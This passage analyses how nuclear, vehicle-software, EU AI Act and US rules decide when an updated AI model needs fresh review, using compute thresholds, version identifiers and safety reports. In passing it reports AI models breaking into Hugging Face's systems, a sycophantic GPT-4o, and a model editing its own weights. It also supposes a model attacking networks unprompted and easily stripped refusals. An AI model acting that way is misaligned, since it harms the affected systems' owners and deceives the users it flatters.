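The proposal would also loosen the eighth criterion. If the NRC had approved an operator's program for checking that its simulations are trustworthy, the operator could change methods within that program without further approval. The NRC would review the process rather than each simulation, much as an office might approve Cursor's retraining loop rather than each Composer checkpoint. According to POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*, the NRC's chairman expected the commission to review a final rule around the end of 2026 or early 2027.

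### Software updates for vehicles

A national authority approves a vehicle type, such as a particular model of van, and the maker can then build many thousands of them without a separate license for each. Part of this approval now concerns software. *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), took effect in January 2021 and covers cars, trucks, trailers and farm vehicles that can receive software updates. The software company itemis notes that the regulation applies equally to updates over the air and by cable in a workshop.

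Intecs Solutions' *R156* (2021) describes the regulation's two parts. The first requires the manufacturer to run a software update management system, which is mostly a set of documented procedures for identifying each software version, working out which vehicles should get an update, checking that the update is compatible with them, and telling owners about it. The second covers the vehicle type itself, including whether it can receive updates safely.

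The RXSWIN, short for "RX Software Identification Number", links the two. The X stands for the number of a UN regulation. Steering falls under Regulation 79, for example, so the number for steering software is an R79SWIN. The vehicle maker defines this number, which represents all the software relevant to the steering approval, even if that software is spread over several control units. According to the testing company UL, an inspector can read the number from the vehicle to find the approval status of individual functions.

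Unlike a hash, the RXSWIN has to change only when an update leads to an extended or new approval. Two cars with the same number could therefore run slightly different software, so the maker must be able to show at any time which software versions each number covers.

### Deciding that an update affects the approval

The manufacturer makes the first decision here too. For each update, it has to consider whether any entry in the approval documents would need to change, whether the existing test results still cover the vehicle, and whether new or altered functions affect the approval. An update that corrects a spelling mistake in the radio menu affects nothing that the authority approved. An update that makes the car steer back into its lane more forcefully probably invalidates some of the steering tests, so the manufacturer would have to apply for an extension and change the R79SWIN.

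Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, explained in a presentation that the authority can grant an extension or a new approval for updates that affect the approval. He pointed out that this isn't enough for a car already on the road, because separate national laws govern its registration. He wanted countries to harmonize those laws so that owners could receive such updates.

Authorities check all this at several points. Before they approve a vehicle type, they assess the maker's update management system and issue a certificate that lasts at most three years. Afterwards, the maker has to produce evidence on request. According to Haldex's *What is R156?*, the occasions for such requests include market surveillance, recalls and periodic inspections.

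Authorities don't entirely trust each other's work, though. When a UN working group discussed whether countries should automatically recognize each other's management-system certificates, several delegations opposed it, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a site that follows vehicle regulation. In May 2026 the group was still discussing how approvals stay valid and how to number them after updates.

### Which change reopens a license, and which version is running

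The nuclear rule sets out which changes reopen a license. There is little need to identify the plant, because it stays at one address where an inspector can visit it. A carmaker, however, may have a million vehicles on the road with different software, so the vehicle regulation focuses on identifying which version each one is running. It also requires the maker to consider whether an update affects the approval, but the limits on how much worse the steering may become are in the steering regulation.

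Neither regime covers AI models, so the comparison is only an analogy. Suppose the fictional model Heron was licensed because it refused to help with nerve agents and couldn't break into a practice network. Its developer then gives it extra reinforcement learning on security tasks, rewarding it for finding flaws in software and proving each one with a working attack. The developer wants to sell it to companies that need to fix their own code.

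Under a nuclear-style rule, the update would not pass screening, because training a model to attack software is clearly relevant to whether it can break into a network. The developer would then test Heron on the practice network ten times. If Heron got in even once, it would have exceeded a limit in the original approval, and the developer would need an amendment regardless of the other criteria.

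If all ten attempts failed, the evaluation would be harder. Suppose Heron's success rate on easier hacking tasks had risen from 40% to 46%. The developer would need over 1,000 attempts with each version to detect a rise of that size reliably, and would also have to decide whether it made a real attack more than minimally more likely. The new training might also create the possibility of a different type of accident. The original examiners considered people who ask Heron to attack a network. If Heron might now attack one unprompted while trying to fix a bug, that possibility alone would require an amendment.

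Under a vehicle-style rule, Heron would have two identifiers, one for its hacking approval and one for its nerve-agent approval. The old hacking results would no longer cover the retrained model, so the developer would apply for an extension and change the hacking identifier. Customers could see that their version had a new approval, and a licensing office could notice if a cloud provider was still serving the old version. A register of model files would help the office check this, since otherwise it would rely on the identifier the provider's server reported.

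The second number would be harder to act on. A carmaker can often change the steering software without changing the brakes, because the two systems run on separate control units. Heron's refusals and its hacking skill are in the same weights, so the developer couldn't assume that security training had left the refusals intact and would have to repeat both examinations.

### Where the analogy fails

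All eight nuclear criteria refer to the safety report. The operator asks whether a change would make an accident more frequent than stated in the report, or cause a type of accident that the report doesn't include. Heron's report contains only two findings, so almost any new misbehavior would be an accident "of a different type". A strict office would reopen the license constantly, while a lenient one might count only nerve agents and break-ins and never look at anything else. A real developer's system card is much longer, but it is still a collection of test results, and doesn't list the accidents a model could cause with an estimated frequency for each.

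The standard criteria may not readily apply even to some reactors. PolicyRisk's *NRC Issues New Risk-Informed Change Guide* summarizes a 2026 NRC notice about plants whose licenses rely more heavily on probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates the chances of many possible sequences of failures. Operators of these plants may need exemptions and special license conditions. If the criteria don't fit a reactor because it uses a different kind of safety analysis, a model with no comparable analysis would need its own criteria.

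Plant engineers can also usually reason from a change to its effects. If they fit a smaller pump, they can calculate how much less water reaches the reactor and whether that is still enough. Nobody can do this for a change in a model's weights, so the developer has to run tests and hope they cover the effects that matter.

Screening would therefore save an AI developer much less work than it saves a nuclear operator. The operator can dismiss most changes because they don't affect a safety system, and an AI developer could also dismiss a memory feature that stores date formats. But the developer couldn't dismiss any retraining, so Cursor would have to give every Composer checkpoint the kind of full evaluation that a nuclear operator does only about five times a year per reactor.

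## When a changed model is a new model under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, regulates changes to AI directly. For high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, how it treats a change depends on what the change affects and whether the company planned it. For general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, it depends mostly on who makes the change and how much computing power they use. Most of the duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a system or model and puts it on the EU market. An organization that uses an AI system in its work is a deployer.

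### When a change to a high-risk system is substantial

A system is high-risk if it serves a purpose listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers areas such as employment, education and law enforcement. It is also high-risk if it is a product, such as a medical device, or a safety component of a product, and that product needs an outside check under the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment showing that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as risk management, data, human oversight and accuracy. The provider does this assessment itself for Annex III uses other than biometrics, such as face recognition.

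Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change, made after the system reaches the market, that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the requirements or alter the purpose for which it was assessed. The modified system counts as new and needs a new assessment, though the provider can reuse tests of anything the change didn't affect.

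Unlike the nuclear rule, the definition has no "more than minimal" threshold. A change counts if compliance is "affected", so on a literal reading an update that made a system more accurate might qualify. Under the EU's general guide to product rules, on which the Act's concept draws, the test is whether a change creates a new hazard or raises the level of risk. That seems a better test, and the European Commission could adopt it in its promised guidance.

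In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) describes a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department later uses the system to pick existing employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a feature that analyzes candidates' videos. Unless the first assessment anticipated these changes, they are probably a substantial modification.

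Schnurr then varies the case in four ways that are much harder to answer. The retailer might use the unaltered system for every job it advertises. It might retrain the model on the last twelve months of applications, which could shift its accuracy for some demographic groups. It might lower the shortlist cut-off on the vendor's settings page, without changing the code or data. Or the vendor might replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer one that predicts noticeably better or worse. Schnurr leaves all four open because the Commission had not yet issued its guidance. The last looks like the strongest candidate, since the first assessment measured the accuracy of a different model.

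Approval here applies to the whole system, so a change can count even if the model's weights stay the same. Schnurr thinks the guidance should cover revised system prompts, new tools and altered filters as well as fine-tuning. That would include an accident like xAI's with Grok's instructions, although a chatbot on a social network probably isn't high-risk.

### Changes planned at the first assessment

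Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after release. Changes to such a system or its performance are not substantial modifications if the provider had already determined them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. A vendor could therefore keep retraining a hiring system on new applications, provided it had planned the retraining and the results stayed within the limits in its risk assessment.

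The Act's treatment of planned changes resembles the FDA's change plans, but FDA staff review a plan before a company can use it, while most Annex III providers would approve their own. Providers can also choose how broad to make the first assessment. A broad one takes more work at the start but saves reassessments later, so they have a reason to describe future changes as loosely as they can.

Planned retraining also carries the risk, as in the medical case, that some runs will fail. Choi and colleagues found that a training recipe that never failed on one task failed in most runs once they adapted it to a related task. They propose that whoever runs the training publish a "recipe card" giving the required score, the failure rate they will tolerate, and an upper bound on the real failure rate, calculated from all runs, including discarded ones. A regulator could ask for such a card as part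 of the documentation under Article 43(4).

Even a well-planned change to one AI system can cause problems in others that use its output. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates a patient's risk before surgery, and its score feeds the system that advises on anaesthetic doses and the one that raises alarms on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its model on a larger and more recent group of patients, as its plan allows, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. A "high risk" score now applies to somewhat different patients, so the unmodified ward system may start missing patients or raising false alarms. The hospital's care has changed even though none of the four systems has undergone a substantial modification.

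Small updates can also add up, as in the medical and nuclear cases. To balance lenient treatment of routine updates, Schnurr suggests that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees much of the Act, could periodically check whether a series of minor updates amounts to a substantial modification, though he worries about the cost. Apple and Microsoft are among the companies that supported or contributed to the series in which his paper appeared, so the paper's preference for leniency is unsurprising. Still, he is right that companies may stop improving their systems if every improvement requires a new assessment.

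### Who becomes the provider

Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that wasn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. The retailer in Schnurr's example made the changes itself, so it would take over the provider's duties from the vendor. A company that builds a CV-ranking tool on someone else's chatbot also becomes a provider, even if it hasn't changed the model.

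The new provider needs to know how the system works. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, requires the original provider to supply technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing. Companies that don't cooperate can now be fined. However, the original provider doesn't have to supply any of this if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A chatbot company could presumably write that into its terms of use, which would leave the CV-ranking company to assess a system it knows little about.

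Ordinary use can also make it unclear whether an employer has become the provider of a high-risk system. Suppose a company gives all its staff a general chatbot, and the HR department begins using it to summarize CVs and compare candidates' degrees. The chatbot now influences hiring, although nobody decided to deploy a hiring system. A strict reading of Article 25 would make many employers providers of high-risk systems. The article assumes that someone chose the system's purpose, so it would be even harder to apply to an AI agent that took on such work by itself as part of a broader task.

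### The dates after the 2026 amendment

None of these duties applies yet. The amendment didn't change the definition of a substantial modification or the exception for planned changes, but it postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Those rules will apply to Annex III systems from December 2, 2027 and to AI in Annex I products from August 2, 2028.

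Systems on the market before the deadline are exempt until their design changes significantly. One unit sold before the deadline exempts later units of the same type and model. Systems meant for public authorities have to comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design hasn't changed.

The phrase "significant changes in their designs" differs from "substantial modification", and the amendment explains it in terms of units and certification, as if for physical goods. The explanation doesn't make clear whether retraining a model changes its design. A vendor that releases a hiring system in November 2027 would have a reason not to update it, even to make it fairer.

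### One model from the first training run onward

General-purpose models have no single intended purpose to compare a change against, so the European Commission uses other criteria, which it explained in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines don't bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

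The guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can produce language or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Its provider must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

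A model's lifecycle begins with its large pre-training run. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), everything the original provider does to the model after that, before or after release, belongs to the same lifecycle and never creates a new model. The same applies to work that others do on the provider's behalf.

Under this rule, only a new large pre-training run would create a new model. The sycophantic GPT-4o of April 2025 was therefore the same model as the version before it. The two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview were also the same model, though one was much better at hacking than the other. A developer could pre-train a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, use another 10²⁶ for reinforcement learning, and still have only one model.

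This is less of a loophole than it seems, because the provider's duties last throughout the model's lifecycle. The provider can't escape them by declaring a version finished, and it doesn't need separate paperwork for every checkpoint. Training compute also accumulates, so a model with 8 × 10²⁴ operations of pre-training and 3 × 10²⁴ of later training has passed 10²⁵ and falls under the stricter rules. But the lifecycle rule doesn't specify when to test the model again, so the trigger for that has to come from another source.

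The rule may also delay some duties. Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply. If later versions count as the same model, the provider of a 2026 version of one of these models would presumably also have until then.

### The one-third test for everyone else

A company that modifies another company's general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's guidelines presume such a change when the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the Commission expects few current modifications to reach that level.

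Suppose a developer trained a model with 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and the model is then modified three times in succession, using 10²⁵ operations each time. The threshold for modifications by others is a third of the original training compute, or about 1.67 × 10²⁵ operations.

| Who makes the three modifications | If each counts separately | If they are added together |
|---|---|---|
| The original developer | Still the same model | Still the same model |
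| One outside company | Never a provider, since each is 20% of the original | A provider after the second, at 40% |
| Three outside companies in turn | Nobody becomes a provider | The total is 60%, but no single company did that much |

Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* describes the criterion as the compute used for "the modification" compared with the compute used for the original model. This wording doesn't settle whether the compute for separate modifications is added together. Adding it seems the better reading when one company makes all the modifications, because the company could otherwise avoid the rule by splitting one training run into three, and because the Act already adds up a provider's own training compute.

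The case is harder when three companies train the model in turn. Adding their work together would make the third responsible for training it didn't do and may know little about. Counting each company separately would leave no one responsible for the whole model, which took 8 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Each new company might also find it easier to stay below the threshold. If the "original" for the third company is the model it received, which took 7 × 10²⁵ operations, its own training adds only 14%.

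Whether updates are counted together matters for companies like Cursor, which builds Composer on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and can retrain it every five hours. If each update took 0.1% of the compute used to train Kimi K2.5, the total would pass one third after 334 updates, or about ten weeks, though no single update would reach that threshold.

If a company doesn't know how much compute went into the original model and can't reasonably be expected to find out or estimate it, fixed thresholds apply instead. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* gives these as a third of 10²³ operations for general-purpose models and a third of 10²⁵ for those with systemic risk. In the example, the fixed threshold would be about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, so a single modification using 10²⁵ would exceed it. The same modification would fall below the threshold for a company that knew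 the original figure. When developers keep their training compute secret, the threshold for companies modifying this model is therefore a fifth as high.

A company that crosses the threshold becomes a new provider, which normally only has to document its own modification, including the added data. But if the original model has systemic risk, the new provider takes on all the duties for such models and has to notify the Commission. Going from 1.6 × 10²⁵ to 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations would take a company from none of these duties to all of them.

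### Why compute is a weak measure of change

A chip that performed 5 × 10¹⁴ operations a second would need about a thousand years to reach the threshold in this example. In three hours it would perform roughly one three-millionth of the threshold, which is about the scale of the University of Illinois experiment in which an open model edited its own weights. The fine-tuning that weakened Heron's refusals could also take very little compute. The test probably fails worst for safeguards, since making a model refuse less doesn't require teaching it anything new.

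The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that compute is an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities. It chose compute because providers can estimate it fairly easily and it combines model size and the amount of data in one number. It says that its approach may change and that it might later use benchmarks to decide whether a model is general-purpose. These are reasonable grounds for using compute to classify a model initially, when there may be little other evidence. They are less convincing for modifications, because the original model is available and someone could run the same tests on both versions.

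The guidelines already allow exceptions when classifying models. A model trained with fewer than 10²³ operations still counts as general-purpose if it can do a wide range of tasks well. The same approach would work for modifications, so that a company would become a provider if its change used little compute but had a large effect. It is unclear whether the Commission would accept this. The legal question is whether the change is significant, and the one-third figure is only an indication of that. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers "specifically when" they exceed one third. It defends the high threshold as a way to spare most companies that fine-tune models from a provider's obligations.

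If a company removes a model's safeguards using little compute, the original developer still has to manage the risks of its own model, which should include the risk that others will remove its safeguards. But on the Commission's account, nobody has to assess the modified version as a model in its own right.

### When the Code of Practice requires an updated report

The criteria for when to retest a changed model come mainly from the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk.

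Before release, a signatory sends the AI Office a Model Report that explains why the model's systemic risks are acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. The signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that this justification has been "materially undermined". The Code's examples include a material change in how people use the model or in its capabilities, tendencies or access to tools, whether through further post-training, new tools or more computation per answer. They also include a serious incident and better evaluation methods that cast doubt on the old results.

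If the company's own change triggers the update, the company must finish a full risk assessment and the new report before it puts the changed model on the market. For its most capable models, it must also send an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the six-month report if the model hasn't changed, if it will release a more capable one within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed.

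This is a much better trigger than a compute threshold. It covers both Heron's network scanner and the newer Mythos Preview checkpoint. It would do less about sycophancy. The chapter requires every signatory to consider the systemic risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Sycophancy would be hard to count as harmful manipulation.

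The "similarly safe or safer" category also allows lighter evaluation. A company can use it for a particular risk if it has a reference model that went through the full process and finds no materially different way for the new model to cause harm. The new model must also score no higher than the reference model on lightweight benchmarks, apart from minor differences, and have no known difference from it that would foreseeably raise the risk. The company can then do without independent outside evaluators, for example. This approach suits an update that only changes a model's tone, but it is riskier when both models already get full marks on a benchmark, as Mythos Preview did on Cybench.

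Between full assessments, signatories run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points they choose, which can be based on time, training compute, stage of development or the number of people with access. They also monitor the model after release, and the results can lead to a full assessment. Cursor's regression tests, run every five hours, are similar but check for lost skill instead of new dangers.

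Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, object that providers decide what counts as a material change to their own safety justification. The Code's list of examples narrows that discretion, and the six-month rule means that the AI Office receives a report even if a developer thinks nothing important has happened. But the AI Office can only question reports it has received, and a developer that wrongly considers a change immaterial sends nothing at the time, like a nuclear operator that makes a screening mistake. The Commission acknowledges in its guidelines that it will always have to assess individual cases. That seems right, but it doesn't explain how the Commission would hear about them.

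Developers also test updates on real users, and it is unclear when such a test counts as putting the changed model on the market. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not "testing in real-world conditions". It allows such tests of high-risk systems under rules that include a plan, registration and participants' consent. Schnurr finds no equivalent for general-purpose models. OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o could therefore count as either development or release. If every such test were a release, developers would have to finish the full assessment before collecting evidence that might belong in it.

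### Updates that users cannot interpret

An update that needs no new assessment can still cause problems for people who rely on the system. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) discusses what happens when expert users can't tell why a system now gives a different answer to the same input. A doctor who has worked with a diagnostic tool for two years knows roughly when to trust it. After a permitted retraining, some of that knowledge is out of date, and the doctor may not know which part.

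Sometimes nobody recorded the relevant information, or it sits in technical documents that the doctor has no time to read during an emergency, or the doctor reads it and finds it too abstract to help. The Act requires documentation, monitoring and instructions for use, but Ferrario and Hatherley argue that it was designed to determine when a system needs reassessment and is too coarse to determine what each user should be told about changes that don't require reassessment.

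Announcing every update would overwhelm users with notices. Ferrario and Hatherley would set disclosure thresholds below the level that triggers reassessment and vary them by audience. A shift in accuracy for one group of patients might be worth a message to doctors, while a software library update would go only to the engineers. The proposal is sensible but leaves others to choose the thresholds, which is the hard part. It also helps only people who use the system. A job applicant rejected by the retrained hiring tool never sees either version and has no earlier answer to compare.

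The Commission hasn't answered this criticism directly. The 2026 amendment requires it to publish guidance on monitoring plans for high-risk systems, with a voluntary template, by September 2, 2027. That guidance could include disclosure thresholds.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The high-risk rules do not yet apply, so no authority has had to decide whether a change was a substantial modification. The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models only since August 2, 2026. The one-third test and the lifecycle rule have probably not come up in a real dispute yet.

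In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others. Andrš (2026) points out in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that, according to OpenAI, a research model used only inside the company had the broadest confirmed role in the attack. She argues that companies can't assume the Act doesn't apply to such a model. A provision in the Act's preamble exempts models that a company uses purely for internal processes, but Schnurr notes that it doesn't cover models with systemic risk.

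Under the Commission's lifecycle rule, an internal model and a released one count as the same model if they come from the same large pre-training run, so the internal model would already be on the market. To claim that its internal version is out of scope, a company might then have to argue that this version is a new model. The Commission would have to find out whether OpenAI's research model shared a pre-training run with anything OpenAI sells.

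The AI Office has gained some tools for such questions. For AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, the amendment lets it demand access, order the company to keep its records, and carry out inspections. It can also close a case by making a company's promises legally binding, and reopen it if there is "a material change in any of the facts". A company could promise, for example, to test each update for sycophancy before release. The AI Office would then have a trigger for action specific to that product, and breaking the promise could lead to a fine.

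## Model updates under US review and in the bills before Congress

The United States has no federal law like the EU's that determines when a changed model becomes a new one. By December 2026, US developers faced a voluntary federal review, three state laws and several bills in Congress. Nearly all of these depend on distinguishing a new model from an update, and most leave that decision to a regulator or the developer.

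### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on June 2, 2026. It gave a group of security agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of models that are unusually good at hacking.

A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building is a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, based on how the model does on a classified benchmark of hacking ability. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the developer and the government choose together. This partner release may be much earlier than the public one. For Mythos Preview, the government's access would have come in the weeks before April 7, when Anthropic gave the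 model to its first partners.

A May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

The order also rules out using its review provisions to create a mandatory licensing or permitting requirement for new AI models, but it doesn't restrict agencies' powers under other laws. According to a law firm's summary on Mondaq, participation may not be very voluntary in practice, because a company that stayed out would risk its reputation and attract national security scrutiny.

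The order doesn't mention updates, checkpoints or versions. Taken literally, it covers any version that scores above the threshold, whatever its predecessor scored. Once a model was covered, each later checkpoint would be too, including one that only fixed its tone.

The agencies may have dealt with this in the framework, which the government hasn't published. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a report that the White House had shared a draft with the leading developers by July 27. An official confirmed on August 3 that the framework was final but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. Participating companies presumably know whether an update needs a new review, but their customers don't.

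The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticizes the order for letting the NSA director both set the standard and decide which models meet it. It proposes that federally funded research centers assess the standards, with government agencies keeping the final decision. Outside assessors would be particularly useful for updates. Without them, if the threshold moved between versions, nobody outside the government could tell whether the model or the standard had changed.

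### Step-changes and version numbers

David Sacks, a technology investor and adviser to Trump on AI, described a narrower rule on X. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* quotes him as writing that the order applies only to "a meaningful step-change in cyber capabilities", such as Mythos, and "not to incremental version numbers of existing models". He said participants had agreed on this in discussions he joined. The agreement isn't in the order, so officials could drop it without amending the order.

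Sacks combined two tests that can give different results. Developers choose their own version numbers, so they can give a large improvement a slightly higher number or, as with the second checkpoint of Mythos Preview, no new number. If review depended only on the version number, a developer could avoid it by calling its next model 5.1 instead of 6.

He probably meant that the size of the improvement should determine whether an update needs review, with version numbers as a rough guide. Officials would then need a baseline for measuring improvement. If they compared each version only with the one before, small gains could add up without a review, as they can with medical devices. The order's fixed threshold avoids this problem, but it also covers trivial updates to a model that has already crossed it.

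Officials soon intervened over a model numbered as an incremental update. Lau, Frame and Lennett (2026), in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, report that the administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its GPT-5.6 models to vetted partners. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, wrote on June 29 that GPT-5.6 was waiting for government approval. The small version number didn't exempt it, either because officials thought GPT-5.6 was a step-change from GPT-5.5 or because they weren't applying Sacks's rule.

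### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The administration had already used a stronger power against Anthropic. The company released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Three days later, according to Lee, the government used export controls to force it to take both off the market. Export controls don't depend on the executive order, so the order's provision against creating a licensing requirement didn't prevent this.

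Lau and colleagues describe the controls as applying to the two models by name, which is how people usually refer to models, but a control could apply to the name, the weights or the safeguards. If it applied only to the names, Anthropic could have sold the same weights under another name, which officials would have been unlikely to accept. If it applied to one set of weights, a short round of further training would have produced new weights it didn't cover. If it applied to the safeguards, Anthropic could have brought the models back by tightening its filters, without changing the weights.

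The withdrawal covered both Mythos and Fable, the version for general users, even though Fable had extra safeguards. Government officials may have been concerned about what the underlying model could do regardless of its filters, or they may have doubted that Fable's filters would hold.

The Commerce Department fully rescinded the controls around the end of June, and access returned less than three weeks after the withdrawal. The department stated that it "reserves the right to reevaluate". Before the controls were lifted, members of Congress from both parties had demanded to know their legal basis, and a legal technology firm had sued.

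Officials who grant a license have to describe what they are licensing, if only by name and version number, and they can attach conditions. They don't have to describe anything when they rescind a restriction, so the episode left no approved version of Fable 5 against which anyone could measure later changes.

This became relevant on September 1, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. On Sacks's reading, they were incremental versions and needed no new review. Under the order's text, the need for review would depend on their scores on the classified benchmark. Those scores might differ, because Fable would probably refuse some of the hacking tasks that Mythos attempts. The NSA could then find that Mythos was covered and Fable wasn't, although the two have the same weights.

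The order doesn't require the government or the developer to announce a review, so unless one of them chose to, the public wouldn't know whether officials had examined the 5.1 models again.

### Five releases in sixteen weeks

Anthropic released models on five dates between June 9 and September 28. For each release, the table gives the latest date on which a full 30-day review could have started without causing a delay.

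| Release | Days since the previous release | Start of a 30-day review |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | – | May 10 |
| July 24 | 45 | June 24 |
| September 1 | 39 | August 2 |
| September 22 | 21 | August 23 |
| September 28 | 6 | August 29 |

The real dates would differ because the order's 30 days are a maximum and end when trusted partners get the model, and some of these releases may have fallen below the NSA's threshold. But if every release had needed the full 30 days, the last three reviews would all have been open at once from August 29 to September 1, and those for the September 22 and September 28 releases would have overlapped for 24 days.

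Under the 90-day limit in the May draft, four reviews would have been open at the same time between June 30 and July 24. Under the 14-day limit that some in the industry wanted, no more than two would ever have been open at once.

Overlapping reviews are mostly a staffing problem. If a single team had reviewed the last three models one at a time, for 30 days each from August 2, it would have finished on September 1, October 1 and October 31. This would have delayed the September 22 release by 9 days and the September 28 release by 33. Other developers' models would have been in the same queue.

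One advantage of parallel reviews is that reviewers can check every model for a problem as soon as they find it in one. If they found on August 30 that the first model helped with attacks when a user claimed to be a security researcher, they could immediately try the same claim on the other two. If they reviewed the models one at a time, they might not look for the problem in the third until October.

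A harder problem is that the model may be unfinished when the review starts. Ai2 post-trained Olmo 3 in about nine days. A developer on a similar schedule would have to submit an unfinished model on day 1 or hold back a finished one for several weeks. Leading companies probably spend longer on post-training, but they have the same incentive to keep working while the government tests. Without a rule on which checkpoint to submit, a 30-day review could describe a weaker model than the one in use, as AISI's first results for Mythos Preview did.

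Thirty-day reviews could not keep up with updates to Cursor's Composer, and Sacks's exemption for incremental versions at least avoids that problem. It seems sensible to exempt small updates from a month-long review, provided that someone checks whether they are small.

### State laws that let the developer draw the line

California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, was the first of the state laws. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must include a summary of the catastrophic risks they assessed.

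The law doesn't define "substantially modified". Instead, these larger developers must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they determine when a model is "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". New York's RAISE Act will require developers to do the same when it takes effect in January 2027.

There is a good argument for letting developers write their own criterion for which updates need a report. They know what they changed and can fit the criterion to how they train. A company that retrains every few hours needs a different one from a company that ships twice a year. Once a company has published its criterion, outsiders can quote it when an update arrives without a report, and California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework.

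Whether a developer must report an update then depends on how precisely its framework defines "substantially modified." Suppose the developer of the fictional Heron writes that a model is substantially modified when further training adds 10% to its compute or when its score on hacking tests rises by 20%. The fine-tuning that taught Heron to help users who claimed to be chemistry teachers with nerve agents would meet neither condition, so the developer would owe no report and would still be following its framework exactly.

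A developer that chose a strict criterion would publish more reports than its competitors, which might make its models look less stable. A vague criterion has no such drawback. Developers can also change the criterion later, but California requires them to publish a materially changed framework and their reasons within 30 days, so the change would at least be visible.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) groups Illinois with California and New York as states that regulate frontier AI through transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. According to Transformer's *The campaign to stop federal AI laws is backfiring*, the Illinois law, SB 315, has the same transparency requirements as the California and New York laws but also requires outside auditors to verify that companies are following their own safety policies. The annual audits start in 2028,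 according to Tam's *United States*.

An Illinois auditor could ask for a list of all the year's updates, including those the company never reported, and check how the company classified a sample of them, much as NRC inspectors read a nuclear operator's screenings. But in a compliance audit, the auditor would check only whether the company followed its own criterion. The auditor could report that Heron's developer had applied its 20% rule correctly every time, but not that the rule was a poor one.

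None of the three laws is a license. The developer decides, reports and releases, and the state can object afterwards.

### What counts as a new model in the federal bills

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three bills in Congress that would give the federal government more power: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, and a revised version of Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to set up an evaluation regime, with a power to block dangerous models. The regulator would therefore decide much of the detail about updates.

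The table sets these bills beside two others from 2026.

| Proposal | When it applies | Models used only inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | When a developer has a new model or makes a substantial modification | Covers risks from internal use |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | When training passes 10²⁶ operations, counting substantial modifications | Coverage begins with training, before any release |
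| AI Kill Switch Act (July) | When a system has cost over $100 million in computing and earned an operator $500 million in the previous year | Not covered |
| MONITOR Act | Before release, when the developer needs approval | The license is for release |
| SAFE AI Act (December draft) | Before internal or external deployment | Covered |

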